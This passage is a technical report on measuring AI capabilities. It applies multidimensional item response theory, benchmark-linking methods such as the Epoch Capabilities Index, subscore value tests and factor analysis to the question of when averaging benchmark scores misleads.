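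When two abilities are correlated in the prior, results on one also change the estimate of the other. Suppose both abilities start with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An examinee then attempts items that measure only θ₁, and the results raise the mean of θ₁ to 1 and reduce its variance to 0.3. The mean of θ₂ rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and its variance falls to 1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.3 ≈ 0.55. With a correlation of 0.3, the mean of θ₂ would rise only to 0.3 and its variance would fall only to 0.94.

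This borrowing is useful when a test has few items for each ability. *An Introduction to Multidimensional Measurement using Rasch Models* (Briggs and Wilson, 2003) used the model of Adams and colleagues to analyse the work of 541 middle-school science students, whom teachers had scored on four abilities. Reliability measures how well estimates capture the real differences between examinees, on a scale from 0 to 1.

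| Ability | Reliability when estimated separately | Reliability when estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and conducting investigations | .71 | .83 |
| Weighing evidence and tradeoffs | .74 | .90 |
| Communicating scientific information | .78 | .80 |
| Understanding concepts | .69 | .79 |

A single science score had a reliability of .90, so the joint analysis recovered much of the precision that the separate analyses had lost. This gain may be overstated. Teachers often scored one answer for several abilities, so 14 questions produced 34 scores, and Briggs and Wilson acknowledge that they ignored the resulting local dependence. It could have inflated the correlations between the abilities (.59 to .83), and therefore how much the estimate of each ability drew on scores for the others.

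Borrowing also means that two examinees with the same results on an ability can receive different estimates of it. Briggs and Wilson invented two students, John and Shelly, who both earn 30 points for designing investigations. Separate estimation puts both at 0.24. Shelly has higher marks on the other three abilities, so joint estimation gives her 0.49 and John −0.08. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.33, so the difference is well within the margin of error, but a student in John's position might still object.

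Students' estimated abilities can also be more strongly correlated than the abilities themselves. Briggs fitted a two-ability model to the answers of 4,493 students on ten items about the parts of words and ten about sentences. The model's estimate of the correlation between the abilities was .75, but the students' estimated abilities correlated at .96. With so few items for each ability, the same answers influenced both of a student's estimates.

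An evaluator can prevent borrowing between abilities by choosing a prior without correlations. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto fitted a model with four abilities to human answers on ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. They found correlations of 0.48 between languages and human sciences and 0.42 between natural sciences and mathematics. But when they used the model to score ten language models, their prior treated the abilities as uncorrelated. This prior makes the scores somewhat less precise if the correlations also hold among language models, but avoids a bias if they don't.

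### Origin, unit and rotation

Nobody observes the abilities directly, so the model needs conventions to set their scales. Without these conventions the model is not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values fit every possible set of results equally well.

The origin is arbitrary because an analyst could add 1 to everyone's θ₁ and subtract each item's a₁ from its intercept without changing any probability. Setting each ability's mean to zero or constraining the item difficulties removes this freedom. *Multidimensional Models*, a software tutorial from the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), has an example with twelve items and two abilities. The software estimates both means, so it can freely estimate only ten difficulties and must constrain one item on each ability. *The Estimation of Polytomous Item Response Models with Many Dimensions* (Volodin and Adams, 2002)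 derives the general limit for Rasch-type models. When all items are pass or fail, the free item parameters and free ability means together cannot outnumber the items.

The unit of each ability scale is arbitrary too, because doubling everyone's θ₁ and halving every a₁ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting the variance of each ability to 1. In Rasch-type models, the designers' chosen weights fix the unit, so analysts can estimate the variances from the data.

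Models with several abilities have a further freedom, because the analyst can rotate the axes. Suppose θ₁ is algebra and θ₂ is geometry, and that they are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new abilities:

φ₁ = (θ₁ + θ₂) / √2 and φ₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √2

The first new scale represents general mathematical ability, and the second represents an advantage in algebra over geometry. They are also uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. An examinee at 2 in algebra and −2 in geometry is at 0 on the first new scale and 2.83 on the second. The table shows three items with zero intercepts.

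| Item | Weights on θ₁ and θ₂ | Weights on φ₁ and φ₂ | Examinee's weighted sum | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Geometry | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Mixed | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every examinee, so no amount of data could show that algebra and geometry are the true abilities.

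Briggs ran into this problem when he analyzed the reading items. The software's initial solution gave all 20 items a negative weight on the first ability, as if better readers were more likely to fail. He then applied varimax, a standard rotation designed to make each item depend mainly on one ability, and all the weights became positive. One item's weights changed from −1.90 and −0.50 to 1.13 and 1.61, while its intercept stayed at 3.32 and its overall discrimination at 1.97. The two solutions fit the data equally well. Varimax happened to put sentence processing first and knowledge of word parts second, and Briggs warns that another run could reverse them. An analyst who labels the axes without checking the weights might therefore swap the two abilities' names.

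Even the correlation between the abilities depends on the rotation. The correlation of .75 came from a method that allows the abilities to correlate, whereas varimax fixes the correlation at zero.

Constraints chosen in advance can remove the ambiguity. If the analyst sets the algebra item's weight on the second ability and the geometry item's weight on the first to zero, the rotated solution in the table is no longer allowed. Briggs also fitted a model that let each reading item depend only on its intended ability, and the correlation rose to .86. In that run, one of the sentence items ended up with no weight on either ability, so the figure is only rough.

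The constraints have to come from theory or a review of the items, and the data may give them little support. Ackerman and colleagues tested whether the Alberta students' answers separated the six supposedly spatial items from the rest. In one analysis, an index of departure from a single ability was 0.13. Values below 0.10 suggest one ability, and values above 1 suggest strong separation. Three of the six items grouped together, but the six never formed their own group. A model with a spatial ability would still have produced a spatial score for every student. The same caution applies to the factors that researchers find in AI results, because a label such as "reasoning" is an interpretation of the weights.

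### When a correct answer lowers an estimate

Suppose an examinee's results on mixed items show that θ₁ + θ₂ is close to 1 but reveal little about either ability separately, and both estimates are 0.5. The examinee then solves a hard item that measures only θ₂, and the estimate of θ₂ rises to 0.8. The sum must still be close to 1 to fit the earlier results, so the correct answer also lowers the estimate of θ₁ to about 0.2.

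Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman (2009), in *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, proved that this effect must occur somewhere in a compensatory test with mixed items if the evaluator uses maximum likelihood estimates, the ability values that make the observed results most probable. With two abilities, changing a wrong answer to a right one on the item that leans most towards θ₂ always lowers the estimate of θ₁. With three or more abilities, the paradox still occurs, but this rule may not identify the item that causes it.

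Posterior means can behave the same way. Finkelman, Hooker and Wang (2010) give an example in *Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* of two examinees with the same results on five items. The sixth item is hard and measures almost only the second ability.

| Result on the sixth item | Estimate of ability 1 | Estimate of ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet attempted | 0.11 | −0.08 |
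| Correct | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Incorrect | 0.24 | −0.56 |

Both examinees had earlier gotten two fairly easy items wrong. If the second ability is high, weakness in the first is the better explanation for those errors. If passing requires at least 0.10 on the first ability and −0.60 on the second, the examinee who got the last item wrong passes and the one who got it right fails.

Hooker and colleagues question whether such models are suitable for high-stakes tests. Rankings can also be unusual with one ability, since ten correct answers may produce a lower estimate than nine if the nine were on more discriminating items. But in the usual models with one ability, correcting a wrong answer never lowers the estimate. With several abilities, a student who did at least as well as another on every item could receive a lower mark.

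Finkelman and colleagues looked for the effect in a real test for fifth-grade students who were learning English. The test measured listening and a combined reading and writing ability, and most items drew on both to some extent. When the prior treated the two abilities as uncorrelated, most students could have noticeably raised at least one of their estimates by getting some items wrong. Depending on the pass mark, between 4% and 20% of those who failed listening would have passed with more wrong answers. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 or 0.8 removed most but not all of these cases. A student could hardly exploit the effect during the exam, since it depends on the item weights and the student's other answers, but it would still be difficult to defend in an appeal.

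Several researchers have replied that the estimates are behaving correctly. Van der Linden shows that the effect arises in a broad class of problems with several unknown quantities, not only in these models. In *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results* (2012), van Rijn and Rijmen identify it with a familiar pattern in Bayesian networks, in which evidence for one explanation makes another less likely. In the two-skill example, passing the A-only task lowered the probability of skill B from 0.36 to 0.22 in this way. Reckase and Luo (2015) add that the extra answer improves the estimates even when the paradox occurs.

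These replies are convincing when the purpose is diagnosis, because the lower estimate of θ₁ best reflects all the evidence. They don't answer the complaint about fairness, since a mark is also a reward and people expect a right answer to count in their favour. Test designers can meet that expectation if each item measures only one ability and each ability is scored separately, but they lose the precision that each estimate gains from the other abilities. Single-ability items (simple structure) aren't always enough without separate scoring. Finkelman and colleagues cite a proof by Hooker that the effect can return when a test measures three or more positively correlated abilities. A public ranking of AI systems by ability could therefore move a system down one list because it had solved an extra task.

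### Comparison with Bayesian networks

The two families usually describe abilities differently. A network like the one for subtraction gives the probability that a student has a skill, which helps a teacher decide what to teach next. An item response model estimates how much of the ability the student has, so it can distinguish two students who are both competent but not equally strong. A network with only two levels per skill would put them in the same category.

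Networks also tend to use more expert input. Experts normally draw a network's arrows and often supply initial probabilities, whereas Reckase's model estimates a weight for every item and ability from the results. This difference is a matter of custom, since the subtraction network also used students' answers to revise its probabilities, and Adams and colleagues let designers fix the weights in advance.

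For a task with four skills, the compensatory item response formula needs only four weights and an intercept, whereas an unrestricted table needs 81 rows. The formula needs fewer numbers because it assumes that the chance of success rises steadily with each ability, which is not true of the balance-beam problems.

The computation needed for a discrete network depends mainly on how many skills each task involves, whereas a grid for continuous abilities grows with every ability added. A grid with 20 points per ability has 400 points for two abilities, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six. Volodin and Adams report that this growth had limited earlier programs for their model to three or perhaps four abilities. They replaced the fixed grid with random sampling and fitted a model with six. Large analyses can still be slow. Taschetto and Fileto needed 11 hours on a 24-core computer to fit a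 four-ability model to 358 exam items.

Bayesian networks and item response models sometimes coincide. Mislevy and colleagues treat an item response model as a Bayesian network whose skill node is continuous, and their method for attaching and detaching tasks works for both. If designers divide each continuous ability into levels and use the logistic formula to fill in the probability tables, they get an ordinary discrete network. The first example in this report, with four ability levels and a Rasch item, is a network of this kind.

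The non-compensatory model also leads to the conjunctive tables of the subtraction network. As its discriminations increase, each logistic term approaches a step from 0 to 1 at that ability's difficulty. In the limit, an examinee succeeds if every ability is above its difficulty and fails otherwise. Adding a small chance of slipping and a small chance of guessing correctly gives the network's rule that success requires every skill.

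## When does averaging benchmark scores mislead, and what does a common scale repair?

Few evaluators of AI systems use either kind of model, and most average the scores instead. Anyone who treats an average as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, as Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2026).

### The average as a measurement model

For most AI evaluations, that theory is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error, and assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score. An evaluator who accepts these assumptions for every question can average the scores, giving each question equal weight.

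An average is a weighted sum, Σ wⱼxⱼ, and someone has to choose the weights wⱼ. Suppose one benchmark has 1,000 questions and another has 100. Pooling all the questions gives the longer benchmark 91% of the weight. Averaging the two percentages gives each benchmark half the weight, so a question in the shorter one counts ten times as much as a question in the longer one. The two methods can rank the same systems differently.

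A benchmark's influence on the average also depends on how widely its scores vary. If two benchmarks have equal weight, but systems score between 20% and 80% on the first and between 90% and 94% on the second, a five-point lead on the first outweighs any lead on the second. The first benchmark therefore determines most of the ranking.

Jo and Wilson compared several theories on the same data. They gave seven small language models eight sets of language tasks, with several wordings of each question. The average and a one-ability item response model mostly ranked the language models in the same order, but differed on how one language model's performance compared across tasks. That language model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but the item response model estimated a higher ability on the word-category task, where the questions were harder.

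Two further models estimated separate skills. In one, the only possible cause of a low score on movie recommendations was weak social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as a second possible cause, and its estimates of social reasoning were much higher. The estimates therefore depend on which skills the evaluator assumes, and the experiment doesn't show which estimates are right.

Some engineers would defend a benchmark as a tool for quick comparisons that doesn't have to measure an underlying ability. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but answer that people who average scores still take a view of which differences matter and which are noise. Their answer is strongest when scores are used to support claims outside the laboratory. A developer can check whether today's version beats yesterday's on the same test without a theory of capability, but a company needs one to tell the public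 that its system has become better at reasoning.

### Why the total is enough under the Rasch model

The earlier derivation showed that, if the Rasch model holds and everyone takes the same items, only the number of passes r carries information about ability. A two-item example shows why it doesn't matter which items the examinee passed.

Let the items have difficulties 0 and 1. In the Rasch model, the odds of passing an item are exp(θ − b). Passing only the easier item has probability P₁(1 − P₂), and passing only the harder one has probability (1 − P₁)P₂. The ratio of the first to the second is

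exp(θ − 0) ÷ exp(θ − 1) = e ≈ 2.72

The ability θ cancels out, so among examinees who pass exactly one item, 73% pass the easier one, whether they are weak or strong. Once we know that an examinee passed exactly one item, knowing which one adds no information about ability.

It remains to show that a higher total always means a higher estimate. The logarithm of the likelihood is rθ − Σ log(1 + exp(θ − bⱼ)), plus a term without θ. Its slope with respect to θ is

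r − Σ Pⱼ(θ)

This slope is zero at the maximum likelihood estimate, the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number, r. Every Pⱼ rises with θ, so a larger r requires a larger θ. Ranking by average therefore gives the same order as ranking by estimated ability. Examinees who pass everything or nothing have no finite estimate, but they still rank first or last.

The argument fails as soon as examinees take different items. Suppose all the questions on an easy benchmark have difficulty −1.5 and all those on a hard one have difficulty 1. These are the expected scores of two systems:

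| System | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 97% | 73% | 85% |
| B | 0 | 82% | 27% | 54% |

If A takes only the hard benchmark and B only the easy one, their averages are 73% and 82%, so the weaker system ranks higher. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can correct this by adding each benchmark's difficulty to the log odds of the score. This gives an ability of 1.0 + 1 = 2 for A and 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 for B.

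### Simulations with missing results

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, measured how badly averages can fail in this situation. Kang simulated results for systems with assigned abilities, removed some of the results, and then ranked the systems in two ways, by the average of their remaining results and by a two-parameter item response model. Kang compared each ranking with the true one using a rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated.

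| Simulated test | Share of results available | Gap between easiest and hardest task | Rank correlation of average with truth | Rank correlation of two-parameter model with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security software | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

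The security test had eight products and six types of attack. Kang deliberately tested one weak product on only the three easiest attacks and the strongest product on only the four hardest. Averaging ranked the third-best product first and the second-best fifth. The correlation of 0.809 barely varied over 20 runs with new random results, so the errors came almost entirely from which attacks each product faced.

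A larger set of simulations covered 150 combinations of the share of missing results and the difficulty gap. In the worst case, with 70% of the results missing and a gap of 5, the average's correlation with the truth fell to 0.24. The item response model's correlation never fell below 0.993. When Kang removed results at random instead of according to difficulty, the average's lowest correlation was 0.77. Missing results cause some error by themselves, but the largest errors occur when weaker systems take easier tests.

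The simulations favoured the item response model, as Kang acknowledges, because Kang fitted the same two-parameter formula that generated the data. Real results may depend on several abilities, and then the fitted model would be wrong too. The near-perfect figures therefore show how well the method works when its assumptions hold. The average can mislead under more general conditions, whenever tests differ in difficulty and the choice of who takes them is uneven.

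### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Published AI results have more gaps than any of Kang's four main examples. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once most systems do well on them, and older systems are rarely tested on new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare systems despite these gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations.

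The index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which has the same role as discrimination. The slope is shallow if a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores then rise gradually over a wide range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale:

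| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates systems near its difficulty better, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

We can estimate the difficulties from systems that have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 0. System A scores 73% on benchmark 1, which gives it a capability of 1. It scores 27% on benchmark 2, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2. System B has taken only benchmark 2 and scored 50%, so its capability is 2, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on benchmark 1. Both systems average 50%, but B's capability is one unit higher.

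Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that made the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, so no single system determined a benchmark's difficulty. They included only systems with scores on at least four benchmarks, since a system with one score can't link its benchmark to any other.

The scale is less reliable when few results link the benchmarks. The reference note *Epoch AI* describes a version of the index that Anthropic built for internal use with many of its own benchmarks. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

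Like the item response models in the previous section, the formula leaves the origin and unit of the scale open. Ho and colleagues fixed both with one benchmark, WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses two well-known systems instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C is a system's raw capability,

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

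A system halfway between the two has an index of 140. The numbers have meaning only in such comparisons, so a system at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI replaced the original calculation with a Bayesian one. Its priors treat all values of capability and difficulty within a wide range as equally likely, and it does not use a system's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page now lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 systems with a score.

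The likelihood is a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is the score μ that the formula predicts, and its standard deviation is

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's noise level, which the model estimates from the data. With s = 0.1, a system with a predicted score of 50% will typically land within 10 points of it. At a predicted score of 95%, the typical deviation is only 4.4 points.

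The high score is less informative about capability despite its smaller deviation, because the curve is so flat there that large differences in capability hardly change the score. With ARC-AGI's slope, 10 points of noise at 50% correspond to about 1.9 index points, whereas 4.4 points of noise at 95% correspond to about 4.4. The LessWrong forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* finds an even larger difference with a simpler model, in which a score of 50% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath determines the index to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within 4. Its gap is wider partly because it assumes equal noise at every score.

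An ordinary average doesn't account for this. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record in November, scored 174. By the formula, they should score 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so including that benchmark in an average would pull the two closer together. In the index, harder benchmarks can keep them apart.

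The Bayesian version also gives a posterior for every system, so Epoch can report a 90% interval and the probability that one system is more capable than another. That probability is 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. A table of averages would show both simply as wins for Astra. Switching to the Bayesian version changed scores by only about one point on average among systems stronger than GPT-4, so its main benefit is that it quantifies uncertainty.

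Perfect scores remain a problem because the beta distribution cannot produce exactly 100%. Epoch replaces them with 99.9%, but another cut-off would be just as defensible. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a system needs 11 more index points for an expected score of 99.9% than for 99%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results.

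### Errors that a common scale cannot correct

In Kang's simulations, results were missing because of the tests' difficulty. AI developers can also choose which results to publish after seeing the scores. Suppose a developer runs a system on four benchmarks whose difficulty equals its capability, each with a slope of 1. The expected score on each is 50%, and the actual scores are 40%, 45%, 55% and 60%. If the developer publishes only the best two, they average 57.5%, and the estimated capability is 0.3 units too high. Knowing the difficulties doesn't correct this error, because the formula uses selected scores in the same way as any others.

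Epoch AI acknowledges this risk for scores that come from developers' reports. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favourable. It also warns that developers can optimise systems for particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those systems are.

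Contaminated benchmarks, whose questions a system may have seen in training, can distort the distances between systems even when they barely affect the ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a similar model to estimate capabilities from 4,605 benchmark scores, then used those estimates to calculate how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When Zhu left out the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the new ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year. A buyer choosing the best system could therefore ignore contamination that would matter to an economist measuring how much better that system is.

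The formula also assumes that one number describes each system, which Ho and colleagues say is untrue. They chose this assumption for simplicity and found that it predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Even so, Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Both the index and an average can be low for a highly specialised system that excels in its own field.

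### When equal weights are good enough

If all the systems have taken all the benchmarks, the choice of weights often matters little. Howard Wainer showed in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) that, for predictions in general, replacing the best possible weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described practical cases, such as predicting how well graduate students would do. Equal weights often predicted new cases as well as weights estimated from data, and sometimes better, because they avoid the error that comes from fitting weights to a particular sample. Both results require the predictors to be on a comparable scale and scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome.

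The effect is stronger when the predictors are correlated, as AI benchmarks are. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks. Take two benchmarks with an ordinary correlation of that size and put their scores on a common scale with variance 1. One evaluator weights them equally, and another gives the first benchmark twice the weight of the second. The correlation between the two totals is

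(3 + 3 × 0.73) ÷ √((2 + 2 × 0.73)(5 + 4 × 0.73)) ≈ 0.99

Even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the figure would be 0.95. Estimated weights are therefore unlikely to change a ranking much when the data are complete, except among systems whose scores were already close. An evaluator with results from only a few systems may do better not to estimate weights.

Sometimes the weights should reflect how a system will be used rather than what each task reveals about ability. Suppose 70% of a company's AI tasks are coding and 30% are translation. System A succeeds on 90% of coding tasks and 60% of translations, and system B on 70% and 95%. The company's expected success rates are 81% with A and 77.5% with B, so it should choose A if all its tasks are equally valuable. With equal weights, B would win by 82.5% to 75%. An item response model could give translation more weight because it separates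 systems better, but that is irrelevant to the company's choice. The weighted average is exactly the expected success rate the company needs, provided that the benchmark tasks resemble its own work.

### Near-duplicate benchmarks

Both averages and one-ability models mislead when several benchmarks test nearly the same thing. Suppose system A scores 80% in coding and 50% in mathematics, while B scores 60% and 80%. With one benchmark for each subject, B has the higher average, 70% to 65%. Adding a second coding benchmark so similar to the first that both systems repeat their scores puts A ahead, 70% to 67%, even though it adds no information about either system.

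In a one-ability model, near-duplicates are a case of local dependence. Two coding benchmarks share whatever makes a system better or worse at coding than its general capability would suggest, but the model treats their results as independent evidence. Suppose that coding results point to an index of 150 and mathematics results to 160, each with a standard error of 6. If the slopes and noise levels stay fixed, the estimate changes roughly as follows:

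| Benchmarks in the calculation | Estimated index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One coding, one mathematics | 155.0 | 4.2 |
| Two identical coding, one mathematics | 153.3 | 3.5 |
| Ten identical coding, one mathematics | 150.9 | 1.8 |

With each copy, the estimate moves towards the coding result and looks more certain, although the copies contain no new information. The distortion can grow when the model also estimates the slopes and noise levels. Because the copies agree with one another, the model can fit them well by shifting its single ability towards coding. They then appear unusually precise as measures of that ability and receive even more weight. An average gives each copy only the weight of one more benchmark.

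The Epoch AI index currently includes old and new versions of FrontierMath, both for tiers 1 to 3 and for tier 4. Systems with scores on both versions have some of their mathematical ability counted twice. The old version can still be useful because it links systems that were never tested on the new one. Epoch's correlations suggest that overlap also affects other benchmarks, though perhaps only mildly. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

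Overlap can occur within a benchmark too. Jo and Wilson note that all the questions usually come from the same people or procedure, and that each question appears in only one wording. A system that handles that style poorly may lose marks throughout, and adding more questions of the same kind will make its low score look more certain without making it more accurate.

An evaluator can average the scores within each group of related benchmarks, then average the group means. In the example, this puts B ahead again. A measurement model can instead include a separate ability for what the coding benchmarks share, like the perception ability in the picture-puzzle example. Either way, the evaluator has to decide which benchmarks belong together, and their subject labels may be a poor guide.

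## How many distinct abilities do AI benchmark results show?

Educational test developers face the same decision when they divide a test into parts and report a subscore for each, such as one for reading and another for mathematics. A subscore is based on fewer questions than the total score, so chance affects it more. It is worth reporting only if it adds information beyond the total.

### When a separate score beats the total

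Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, turned this requirement into a statistical check. An examinee's true subscore is their average score over many equivalent versions of one part of the test. We can estimate it from the observed subscore or from the observed total score. The subscore has added value if the estimate from the observed subscore has the smaller average squared error.

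To compare the two estimates, start with an observer who simply gives everyone the group average. Using the observed subscore instead removes a share of that observer's squared error equal to the subscore's reliability. Using the observed total removes a share equal to

(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70, the total score has a reliability of 0.92, and their true scores have a correlation of 0.95. The subscore removes 0.70 of the error in estimating the examinee's ability in that part of the test, and the total removes 0.95² × 0.92 = 0.83. The total is therefore the better estimate, even though most of its questions come from other parts. If the correlation is only 0.80, the total removes 0.80² × 0.92 = 0.59, and the subscore is better. With these reliabilities, the two are equally good at a correlation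 of 0.87.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the test to an American exam for future primary-school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects.

| Subject | Error removed by the subscore | Error removed by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
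| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics subscore passes. Sinharay and colleagues describe a hypothetical examinee, Mary, who got 12 of the 30 mathematics questions right, compared with an average of 19.4, although her total score was only slightly below average. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from the subscore, 18.3 from the total, and 14.4 from the best combination of both. The combination removes 87% of the error. Like a multidimensional item response model, it uses correlations between abilities to improve the estimate.

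They also built three short versions from the exam's questions, with ten science questions each. Of the 6,035 examinees who did badly in science on one version, 34% and 49% scored above the cut-off for the bottom quarter on the other two. A school that assigned extra science lessons after one short test would often have chosen the wrong people.

Most subscores fail Haberman's test. *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) surveyed 25 tests in regular use and found that 16 had no subscore that passed. Only some subscores passed on the other nine, although those tests had at least 24 questions per subscore on average. The paper's simulations suggest that, to pass, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

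The same exam can have both useful and useless subscores. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives an example from an exam for doctors in training. One subscore had a reliability of 0.86 and a noise-corrected correlation of only 0.41 with the rest of the exam, and it removed almost twice as much error as the total score did. Another had a reliability of 0.73 and a correlation of 0.97, and the total score was clearly better. Subscores for larger parts of an exam can add value even when those for smaller parts don't. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) reports that Haberman found added value in the two section scores of the SAT, an American college admission test, but in none of the scores for smaller parts.

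AI benchmarks can pass this test more easily because many have hundreds or thousands of questions and because AI systems differ widely in strength. Suppose a benchmark score has a reliability of 0.97, the total score has a reliability of 0.99, and their true scores correlate at 0.95. Estimating the benchmark's true score from its own observed score removes 97% of the error, while estimating it from the total removes 89%. So even if one general factor accounts for most of the differences between AI systems, separate scores can still be worth reporting.

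*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* appears to support the opposite conclusion, but its calculation could not have detected a second ability. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave 29 AI systems 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects. They calculated that a single ability accounts for 99.8% of what the questions have in common. Their formula uses estimates from a one-ability model and treats everything else as noise in single questions, which averages out over a long test. It would still give 99.3% if each of the 428 questions had a correlation of only 0.5 with the ability.

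Sharma and colleagues also found correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 between systems' estimated ability in each of the four largest subjects and their overall ability, and concluded that the subject scores add little. Haberman's test suggests otherwise. The same formula implies a reliability of at least 0.94 for every subject. If that holds for mathematics, where the correlation was 0.81, the total removes at most 0.81² ÷ 0.94 = 0.70 of the error, far less than the separate score removes. With only 29 systems, neither the correlation nor the reliability is very trustworthy. Better evidence for their view is that, once they allowed for overall ability, questions from the same subject were no more alike than questions from different subjects.

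### One dominant factor in capability benchmarks

Haberman's test evaluates scores that someone has already defined, whereas researchers use factor analysis to look for groupings in the results. Factor analysis approximates the correlations between benchmarks using a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance.

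The correlations between benchmarks determine the size of the first component. If k benchmarks are each scaled to have variance 1, their total variance is k. If every pair also has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for 1 + (k − 1)r of that total. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, this is 9.69 out of 12, or 81%.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found almost exactly this pattern in results from July 2026. The data came from the testing company Artificial Analysis and covered 96 configurations of AI systems, some of which were the same system with different reasoning settings. The 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the total variance (9.53 of 12).

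Random data also produce components of unequal size, so analysts need a rule for deciding which ones are real. Parallel analysis generates many random datasets with the same number of rows and columns, and retains a component only if it exceeds 95% of its random counterparts. In Zhu's data, the first component easily exceeded its threshold of 1.79, but the second, at 0.91, fell well short of its threshold of 1.57. By this rule, the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools did not form a separate factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 language models and ten benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variance.

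Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2023 study that was the first to apply factor analysis to language models and found three factors, and a 2024 study that found a general factor accounting for 66% of the variance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors, using 60 language models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu attributes part of the disagreement to the rules for retaining factors. The study that found eight used a looser rule, which accepts any component that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark.

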